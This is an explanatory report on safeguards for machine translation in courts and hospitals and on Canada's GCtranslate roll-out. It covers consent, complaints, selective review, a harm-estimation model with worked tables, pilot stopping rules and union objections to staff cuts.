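Spulak's guide for state courts and guidance from the SAFE-AI Task Force, which writes voluntary guidelines for AI in interpreting, both deal with the members of the public being served. The task force published its guidance in July 2024, and the trade magazine MultiLingual argues that its principles also apply broadly to translation. The task force later added checklists to help organisations decide when to use AI, when to combine it with people, and when to use only a qualified interpreter (SAFE AI Task Force, 2025).

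**Notice.** Spulak says that courts should tell people when a machine has translated something, that the translation may be wrong, and that they have the right to ask for a human. A professional legal translator should write the notice in each language. The notice may stop someone from relying on a translation error, though it doesn't prevent the error. It also needs to direct people to someone who can help. California's sample notice advises website users to check with the court, its self-help centre or a lawyer. But according to Language Access Advocates, a self-help office in Yuba County gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence restraining-order forms in English and told her to use Google Translate. If nobody who receives the notice asks for a human, people may not have understood it or may not believe that a human is available.

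Both sets of guidance require informed consent for in-person conversations. Under the SAFE-AI guidance, people should be able to decline machine translation, confident that a human will help them in good time. Staff can't use the machine to ask for consent, because the person would have to rely on its translation to decide whether to rely on it. They can use a professionally translated card instead. A refusal rate of zero is a bad sign, because it may mean that the wait for an interpreter is too long.

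**Letting people switch to a human at any time** limits the damage when a conversation goes wrong or turns to a serious subject. Sleap (2026) reports in *Plan to expand AI translation at courthouses halted after advocates find fault* that clerks at San Diego's civil counter had both a state translation app and a telephone service. They used the app about once a month and preferred the telephone. The app had trouble with people who spoke quickly, and it didn't offer Mandarin or Haitian. A simple rule would be to call an interpreter as soon as either person has had to repeat something twice. The court could then log how long each call takes to connect and how many people leave before it does.

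**Complaints.** Spulak's minimum for a complaint procedure covers these points:

- how to complain and how to submit evidence
- who decides, and on what information
- what redress is possible
- how the person will learn the outcome

People should always keep the right to sue or appeal, whether or not they use the complaints procedure. Complaints reveal only the errors that people notice, so a court that receives no complaints still has to check a sample of translations itself.

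Spulak also wants courts to keep the inputs and outputs of machine translation for audits and for deciding complaints. In California, stored records made it possible to check translations later. At least 32 of the state's county courts used its translation app at counters and self-help centres at various times from about 2020, with no translator reviewing the conversations. In December 2023, legal aid advocates began requesting the records from the Judicial Council and 13 county courts. They had qualified translators compare the stored Spanish with the app's English.

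In one conversation, someone asked a court clerk for the final document in a DUI (driving under the influence) case because their lawyer needed it, apparently for immigration proceedings. The translation app wrote "I have an IUD", which is a contraceptive device. The clerk asked which paperwork they meant. The person explained again, the app wrote "IUD" again, and the clerk replied that the court had no cases for them.

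The record shows that the error began when the app transcribed the spoken "DUI" as *DIU*, the Spanish abbreviation for an IUD. The app then translated *DIU* correctly. Someone who had only the English would have blamed the translation, and a better translation system might have made the same mistake. A record of a spoken exchange therefore needs the transcript as well as the translation, and ideally the audio. The advocates chose their examples to make a case against the app, so the examples can't be used to estimate an error rate. They still raised serious doubts, and in October 2026 the Judicial Council cancelled its plan for AI translation at counters statewide, pending a review of accuracy and efficiency.

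Keeping records can conflict with privacy. The SAFE-AI guidance says that people should be able to refuse data storage without penalty, but someone who refuses has no transcript to support a complaint. A court could ask separately for consent to keep its own confidential record and for consent to any use of the data by the vendor. If the person refuses both, an interpreter is the better choice. When Orange County began preparing to translate juvenile reports, its managers listed keeping the translated copy among the legal issues still to be resolved.

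### Whether review defeats the purpose

The argument for skipping review to save time is weak for a page of discharge instructions, which takes minutes to review, but much stronger for long documents. A 100-page juvenile report contains roughly 180,000 characters, so even Sarti and colleagues' fastest editors would need about 10 hours to correct it, around three times as long as an interpreter takes to translate it aloud. Full review of every report would have made Orange County's shortage worse.

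Supporters of review reply that translators can concentrate on the risky parts, but how well this works depends on who or what picks those parts. Software can highlight suspect words, but Sarti and colleagues found that highlights did not make editors consistently faster. On social media posts, two thirds of the translators who used highlights were up to three times faster than they were without them, but on medical texts the same proportion were up to twice as slow. Highlights based on other professionals' corrections were only modestly more useful than automatic ones, so better detection alone may not fix this. Software also can't highlight a sentence that is missing from the translation. Seibold and colleagues trained a model to predict which segments of a radiology report an expert would correct, but they caution that a correction isn't evidence of harm to a patient.

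Choosing which parts to review by their content is more promising, because staff usually know in advance where an error would matter. In a juvenile report, those parts would include the allegations against the parent, the dates and the recommendations to the judge. If they fill 10 of the 100 pages, the fastest editors could correct them in an hour. The reviewer should have the whole report open, since a word's meaning may depend on an earlier page, and the other 90 pages should be labelled as unchecked. American hospitals have less freedom to choose, because federal law requires review of the whole text when it is critical to a patient's care.

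Partial review also needs to be checked. A court could have a translator read a few randomly chosen unreviewed pages from every tenth report and record any error that could have changed what the parent did or said in court. If such errors keep turning up, the important information isn't where the court thought it was, and translators need to review more of each report.

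## Deciding, piloting and expanding

By this stage a hospital knows what the law requires, how often its system makes harmful errors and roughly how many of them its reviewers catch. Two managers can still reach opposite decisions from the same figures if one compares machine translation with the service people get today and the other with the service they ought to get.

### The dispute over the baseline

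People who take today's service as the baseline point out that many people get little of it. An Armenian-speaking patient may go home with a page in English and wait two days for a translation. Court and colleagues report that an estimated 6.4% of residents over the age of five in the area around the Ohio 911 centre speak English less than "very well", but interpreters worked on only about 0.6% of the centre's calls in 2024. Some callers with limited English probably managed without an interpreter or had a relative call for them, so the gap overstates how many people went without help. It still suggests that an interpreting service can fail to reach many of the people it is for.

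Language barriers in hospital are associated with harm. Divi, Koss and colleagues (2007), in *Language proficiency and adverse events in US hospitals*, compared reports of adverse events (incidents in which care harmed a patient or could have done) from six hospitals. Of the events involving patients with limited English, 49.1% caused physical harm, against 29.5% of those involving English speakers. Communication errors were also a more common cause, at 52.4% against 35.9%. The study counted only incidents that staff reported, so it could exaggerate the difference in harm if minor incidents went unreported more often when staff and patients couldn't talk to each other. Even so, holding back a decent system for a year to perfect the safeguards could expose that year's patients to harm that the system might have prevented.

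Court and colleagues want institutions to compare machine translation with the qualified human interpreting that the law promises. They say that press coverage usually compares it with no language help at all. Well-meaning people can then praise a tool as going "above and beyond" when it is worse than the interpreter a caller was entitled to.

This argument is most convincing when the institution itself created the low baseline. If a hospital cuts its interpreting budget, patients wait longer for an interpreter and an app looks better by comparison, so the hospital can use the app to justify further cuts.

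Hospitals can sometimes afford to provide professional interpreters. *Convenient Access to Professional Interpreters in the Hospital* (Karliner, Pérez-Stable and Gregorich, 2017) studied a hospital floor that had an interpreter telephone at every bedside for eight months. Among patients aged 50 or over with limited English, the share who were back in hospital within 30 days fell from 17.8% to 13.4%, while among English speakers it rose from 16.7% to 19.7%. The improvement disappeared when the telephones became harder to get hold of. The researchers estimated that the hospital saved about $161,000 a month after paying for the interpreters. The study covered one floor and was not a randomised trial, but its results seriously challenge the claim that human help is unaffordable.

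Both studies are about language barriers in general, and neither isolates what happens to patients who take home a page they can't read. They show that the barrier matters and that interpreters help, but not how much of that benefit a translated page would provide.

Today's service seems the right baseline for patients in the next few weeks, because they can't use interpreters the hospital hasn't yet hired, and the promised service seems right for the budget and any permanent arrangement. A hospital can write both baselines into its decision, with the date by which it intends to provide the promised service. It can also count interpreter hours before and after launch. If they fall, someone should find out whether staff have moved serious conversations to the app.

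### One page, two languages, four options

Suppose a US hospital wants families to have written discharge instructions in Spanish and Somali. It could give them only the English page, add a raw machine translation immediately, add a machine translation that an on-call translator has reviewed, or send a professional translation two days later. Under every option, an interpreter explains the page aloud before the family leaves.

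A translation that arrives late does harm by its absence, and one that arrives with errors does harm by its content. A simple formula counts both:

$H = dN + (1 - d)fs$

Here $H$ is the expected number of harmful mistakes per family. $N$ is the number a family would make over the whole recovery if it never got a page it could read, and $d$ is the share of that risk that has passed by the time a readable page arrives. $f$ is the number of sections on the page with a clinically impactful error, and $s$ is the chance that such a section leads the family into a harmful mistake. So $dN$ is the expected number of harmful mistakes due to delay, and $(1-d)fs$ is the expected number due to errors on the page. $d$ is 1 if the family gets only the English page and 0 if it gets a translation at discharge.

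| Input | Spanish | Somali | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed sections per page, machine | 0.29 | 4.0 | The Seattle test |
| Flawed sections per page, professional | 0.29 | 0.56 | The Seattle test |
| Flawed sections that reviewers put right | 70% | 70% | Assumed |
| Chance that a flawed section leads to a harmful mistake | 10% | 10% | Assumed |
| Harmful mistakes per 1,000 families with English only | 200 | 200 | Assumed |
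| Share of those mistakes made in the first two days | 30% | 30% | Assumed |

For a professional translation into Somali, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.56 × 0.1, or about 0.099 mistakes per family. These are the results for every 1,000 families:

| Option | Spanish | Somali |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 200 | 200 |
| Raw machine translation at discharge | 29 | 400 |
| Reviewed machine translation at discharge | 9 | 120 |
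| Professional translation after two days | 81 | 99 |

The best of the four options is to use reviewed machine translation for Spanish and professional translation for Somali. In Spanish, the wait accounts for 60 of the 81 mistakes under professional translation, so a family is better off with a good draft today than a good translation on Thursday. In Somali, the draft is so bad that the family is better off waiting.

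The Spanish figure of 9 is probably too low, because reviewers may accept wording that Seattle's graders would have marked, as the professional translators in Seattle evidently did. But the Spanish decision doesn't depend on how much the reviewers correct, because even if they corrected nothing, the total would be 29, still well below 81.

The best option for Somali changes to reviewed machine translation if reviewers correct more than about 75% of the flawed sections, or if more than about 44% of the risk falls in the first two days, as it might when a child starts a new medicine that evening. Halving the number of mistakes with English only, from 200 to 100, changes the totals but not the best option in either language.

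Raw Somali output looks worse than no translation, with 400 mistakes against 200. Families would probably recognise some of it as nonsense and ignore it, which would lower the 400. But if even 1 flawed section in 20 misled them, they would be no better off than with the English page. In Spanish, about two in three flawed sections would have to mislead them before raw output was as bad as English only.

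A reviewer who has to repair nearly every section of a Somali draft is close to translating it from scratch, so the assumption that the page will be ready at discharge is also doubtful. If the hospital is willing to pay for an on-call Somali reviewer, it could instead ask that person to translate the page without the draft, an option missing from the list. A page of typical length takes about 50 minutes to translate. At Seattle's professional error rate, this would lead to 56 mistakes per 1,000 families, the lowest figure for any Somali option. The people who insist on the legal baseline have a good point here, because a comparison can only pick the best of the options it includes.

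US law rules out using the English page alone or raw machine translation, so the choice is between the bottom two rows. A hospital would need to use its own error rates instead of Seattle's. The formula counts a missed appointment and a tenfold overdose as one mistake each, so it is worth running again with only the potentially fatal errors.

### Refusing a language or a kind of text

Approving machine translation for Spanish but not Somali means that a Spanish-speaking family gets its page within the hour while a Somali-speaking family waits two days. That looks unfair, and some managers will want to treat both languages alike, but it is better to spend the savings from the Spanish drafts on Somali translators. Refusing both languages would make Spanish-speaking families wait without helping Somali-speaking ones, and approving both would give Somali-speaking families worse instructions.

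A refusal can be as narrow as the evidence allows. The hospital might approve machine drafts of wound care instructions in Spanish but have a person translate changes to medication. It might refuse to use machine translation for letters to Somali-speaking patients but let a clerk use it to sort incoming letters in Somali.

An organisation that decides against machine translation for a task needs to give staff an alternative and set a date to test again. Systems improve quickly, so a refusal based on a 2024 model could easily remain in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. Somali-speaking families, for example, might be left waiting for a translation that a newer system could have drafted well.

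### A pilot that can fail

A pilot can show what a test on old documents can't, such as whether reviewers answer at 3 a.m., whether nurses choose the right language from the menu, and whether the page reaches the family before they leave. It is useful only if the hospital writes down beforehand what result would end it.

Before the first family takes part, the system should have passed its test, and the software should be saving the original, the draft and the corrected version of each page. Staff need to know how to report a problem, and one named person needs the authority to switch the system off without calling a meeting. The numbers below are invented and apply to reviewed drafts in Spanish.

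| Stage | Who gets the translations | What a second translator rechecks | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background run | Nobody; families get the usual service | All 50 pages | No wrong drug or dose after review, and 45 pages ready within an hour |
| One ward | 100 families, over three months at most | Every page, on the same day | At most two pages with a clinically impactful error |
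| Four wards | About 250 families a month, for six months | 1 page in 5 | No month that triggers the stopping rule |
| Whole hospital | About 500 families a month | 1 page in 10 | A fresh decision every year |

The background run takes some translators' time but exposes no patients to the system, so even a US federal agency whose pilot is exempt from the usual minimum practices has little excuse for skipping it.

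Two flawed pages in 100 would be a good result, but the true rate could still be about 6%, so rechecking has to continue as more pages are translated. The pilot can also measure how long each page takes and what families understand. An interpreter could telephone 30 families the next day and ask which medicines they are taking, how much and when. The pilot will be too small to show whether fewer patients return to hospital. Karliner and colleagues needed 8,077 discharges, 1,963 of them by patients with limited English, to detect a change of about four percentage points.

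Anyone who sees the results should be able to report an incident, including interpreters, pharmacists and families. Each report should include the saved texts and the date of the translation, so that someone can tell whether the nurse's note, the machine or the reviewer introduced the error. The dangerous errors that reviewers catch are also worth logging. Reviewers won't catch all of them, so a rise in the number caught is an early warning that more may be getting through.

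### When to stop, and when to test again

Some errors justify stopping at once. If a page with a wrong drug or dose reaches a family, the hospital should suspend machine translation for that kind of text until it knows what caused the error, regardless of the average translation quality. It should also use its records to find and call other families who may have received the same mistake.

Lesser errors need a count, since a few will turn up even when nothing has changed. Suppose the hospital accepts that 2% of reviewed pages contain a clinically impactful error, and rechecks 50 pages a month. It could stop whenever four or more of the 50 are flawed. This is how often that rule would act:

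| True share of flawed pages | Chance of stopping in any one month |
|---|---|
| 2% (as accepted) | 2% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 10% | 75% |

The rule gives few false alarms and would very probably catch a jump to 10% within two months, but a drift to 5% could go unnoticed for several months. A limit of three flawed pages would catch this drift sooner, but would give a false alarm in about 8% of months. These figures assume that the second translator spots every error, so detection will take longer in practice.

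A hospital that issues only 600 Armenian pages a year and rechecks one in five would take five months to collect 50 rechecked pages. Rechecking every page makes more sense for languages with so few pages.

The hospital needs to test the system again whenever the model changes. Vendors don't always announce changes, but the hospital can check for them by translating the same 100 reserved texts every month and having a program compare the output with last month's. Language models often word the same text slightly differently each time, so the hospital first has to measure how much variation is normal. When the output changes much more than that, translators grade the new version against the original acceptance rule, and every page gets a second check until they finish. A new discharge template also requires this grading and second check.

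Every pilot should also have an end date. Without one, a trial on a single ward can become the hospital's normal practice because nobody had to decide whether to continue it.

### How Canada built and expanded GCtranslate

Canada's federal government works in English and French, and its Translation Bureau employs about 1,300 people to translate between them and into other languages. Reevely and Hemmadi obtained a presentation that the Bureau had prepared in December 2024 (*Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator*, 2025). According to the presentation, demand from departments had fallen by 17% in a year, even though they were writing more. The Bureau concluded that public servants were pasting government text into free websites to translate it. Some departments had also built their own tools, and the Justice Department's had processed more than 57 million words in its first year.

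The Bureau responded with GCtranslate, which translates only between English and French. It trained the tool on 8 billion words of its own bilingual text. Public servants can use it for material up to "Protected B", the level for information whose release could cause serious injury to a person, an organisation or the government.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | Trial begins at Public Services and Procurement Canada, the Bureau's parent department, which has about 19,000 staff |
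| 25 September 2025 | Five more bodies join, including the Finance Department and the federal police; the Treasury Board Secretariat joins later |
| 30 April 2026 | Government-wide roll-out begins, in steps that run to March 2027 |
| 21 May 2026 | The Treasury Board Secretariat makes it the default AI translation tool for routine internal texts |

In the Canada School of Public Service's *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026), Zepporah Toh, a senior director at the Translation Bureau's parent department, says that staff had grown impatient with waiting days or weeks for translations. The free tools they turned to were insecure and missed the features of Canadian French. Toh also says that most of what people put through GCtranslate had never gone to the Bureau. The relevant comparison, at least for everyday texts, is therefore with Google Translate.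 On that comparison the case for GCtranslate is strong, even on confidentiality alone.

Toh advises other projects to "start small, scale fast". The team released the smallest version that staff could use, then added organisations. But executives wanted it quickly, and Toh says there was no time for all the usual approval steps. Toh wants governments to move at "the speed of AI and not the speed of government". Some of the approval steps may have produced documents that nobody reads, and Toh accepts that checks have a purpose. However, outsiders can't tell which checks the team skipped.

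### Which texts go to a translator

The guidance for staff is clearer than most. Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* has five questions, on whether errors could harm someone's reputation, misinform people, lead to complaints or legal action, endanger health or safety, or violate language rights. If any answer is yes, a professional should review the translation or do the whole job. Slides in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCtranslate* add examples:

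| Errors could have serious consequences | AI translation is appropriate |
|---|---|
| Laws, regulations and orders | Informal emails between colleagues |
| Submissions to Cabinet | Invitations to internal meetings |
| Anything for public release, including web pages and social media posts | Chat messages |
| Health and safety advice | Personal notes |
| Calls for tender and contracts | Minutes of internal meetings |

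The last entry on the right is questionable because minutes can record a safety decision or a complaint against an employee, and someone may rely on them years later. An official who used the five questions would identify such a case, but a busy official is more likely to remember the list than the questions.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* requires institutions to have a professional translator review "high-impact" translations, such as those for the public or for ministers. It strongly recommends reviewing all other translations but doesn't specify who should do it. Staff may receive a weaker version of these rules. *Discover GCtranslate*, El-Komos's announcement to employees of the national parks agency, strongly recommends consulting the Bureau about high-visibility or safety-related content, but the notice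 makes review of public-facing text compulsory. El-Komos also mentions that a translator typically replies within one business day. This matters because people are much more likely to follow a rule that delays them by a day than one that delays them by two weeks.

### What the government has published

The official figures mostly measure volume. The Government of Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025) reports that the tool translated more than 60 million words in its first three months. By June 2026 the total was over 300 million words, or more than 800,000 pages, according to the government's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). The department's slides also report an average of 800 users a day and a satisfaction rate above 90%.

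There is much less evidence on quality. Jean-François Lymburner, the Bureau's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that its language professionals had judged the output better than that of other tools (openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #3 for Official Languages in the 45th Parliament* has the transcript). Those professionals are well placed to judge, and the Bureau's decision to ask them counts in the tool's favour. But "better than Google Translate" is a comparison with a low baseline, and no figure shows how much better the tool is. The 2026 announcement describes the pilot as successful but gives no error rate or criterion for failure.

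Many English-speaking officials can't judge French, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy. The 800,000 pages translated so far show that people want the tool. If, hypothetically, 1 page in 1,000 contained a critical error, 800 pages would already have one.

MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (November 2026) reported that many errors had been found in the tool's first six months, but these reports don't establish how often it makes errors. Regularly sampling its translations and publishing the results would show whether the errors were isolated cases in a very large volume of text or signs of a more serious problem. Elizabeth Marshman, a translation scholar at the University of Ottawa, had called for careful evaluation and monitoring a year earlier in an interview with Capital Current.

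Under the notice, institutions have 90 days to confirm that they have adopted the tool, and the Secretariat will reassess the instruction within two years. But confirming adoption doesn't show whether the tool is accurate. The Bureau also plans to retrain the model periodically, so by the 2028 reassessment the software may have changed several times since the pilot. Repeating the test after each retraining and publishing the results would be a modest addition, since the Bureau's translators already assess the output.

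### The union's objection

The Bureau plans to shrink by 339 employees over five years, through retirements and resignations. CAPE (2025), the union that represents the translators, says this is nearly a quarter of the workforce. The union wants the government to cancel the cuts and make the Bureau's services free and compulsory for departments again.

The union's main argument is that French speakers will get worse text than English speakers if translation quality falls, which it calls a "two-tier system". More than 90% of federal translation is from English into French, the union told The Canadian Press in *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026). Antoine Hersberger, a vice-president of the union, gave Capital Current the example of someone who misses a tax credit because a machine mistranslated the explanation. Under the government's guidance, a translator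 should have reviewed that page before publication. The example is therefore a fair objection to poor compliance with the guidance, but nobody has published figures on compliance.

The union is defending its members' jobs, and the timing is useful to it. Rebei (2026), in *« Le français en paye le prix »*, reports that three public service unions and opposition politicians denounced the cuts together on the eve of collective bargaining. Hersberger's claim that clients usually return to human translators after a few months is also hard to reconcile with the fall in demand. These points don't refute the argument about French speakers. Kelly Burke, the official languages commissioner, has no jobs to protect and also says a qualified professional needs to be involved.

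The launch may also have benefited French. The department told Capital Current that translation from French into English had increased noticeably since then, which may mean that more French-speaking officials now write in their own language and leave the translating to colleagues.

The Bureau justifies the smaller workforce by falling demand and says it will adjust if demand recovers. But staff turned to free tools partly because translation took too long. The drop in requests then became a reason to employ fewer translators, which could make waits longer. Court and colleagues warn about something close to this. Demand for translation is a poor measure of the need for it when staff can use a free, instant tool instead.

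GCtranslate also creates work for translators, because users can ask them to check its output. The parent department's 19,000 staff translate about a million words a day with the tool. If all 350,000 public servants used it at the same rate, they would translate about 18 million words a day. Assuming a reviewer can check 6,000 words a day, the government would need about 60 full-time reviewers if 2% of the output needed review, and about 300 if 10% did. The higher figure is nearly as many people as the Bureau plans to lose. These estimates are rough, because the percentages and the reviewer's pace are assumptions and the first departments may be unusually heavy users. The government could replace the most important assumption with a fact by publishing what share of GCtranslate's public-facing output translators have checked.
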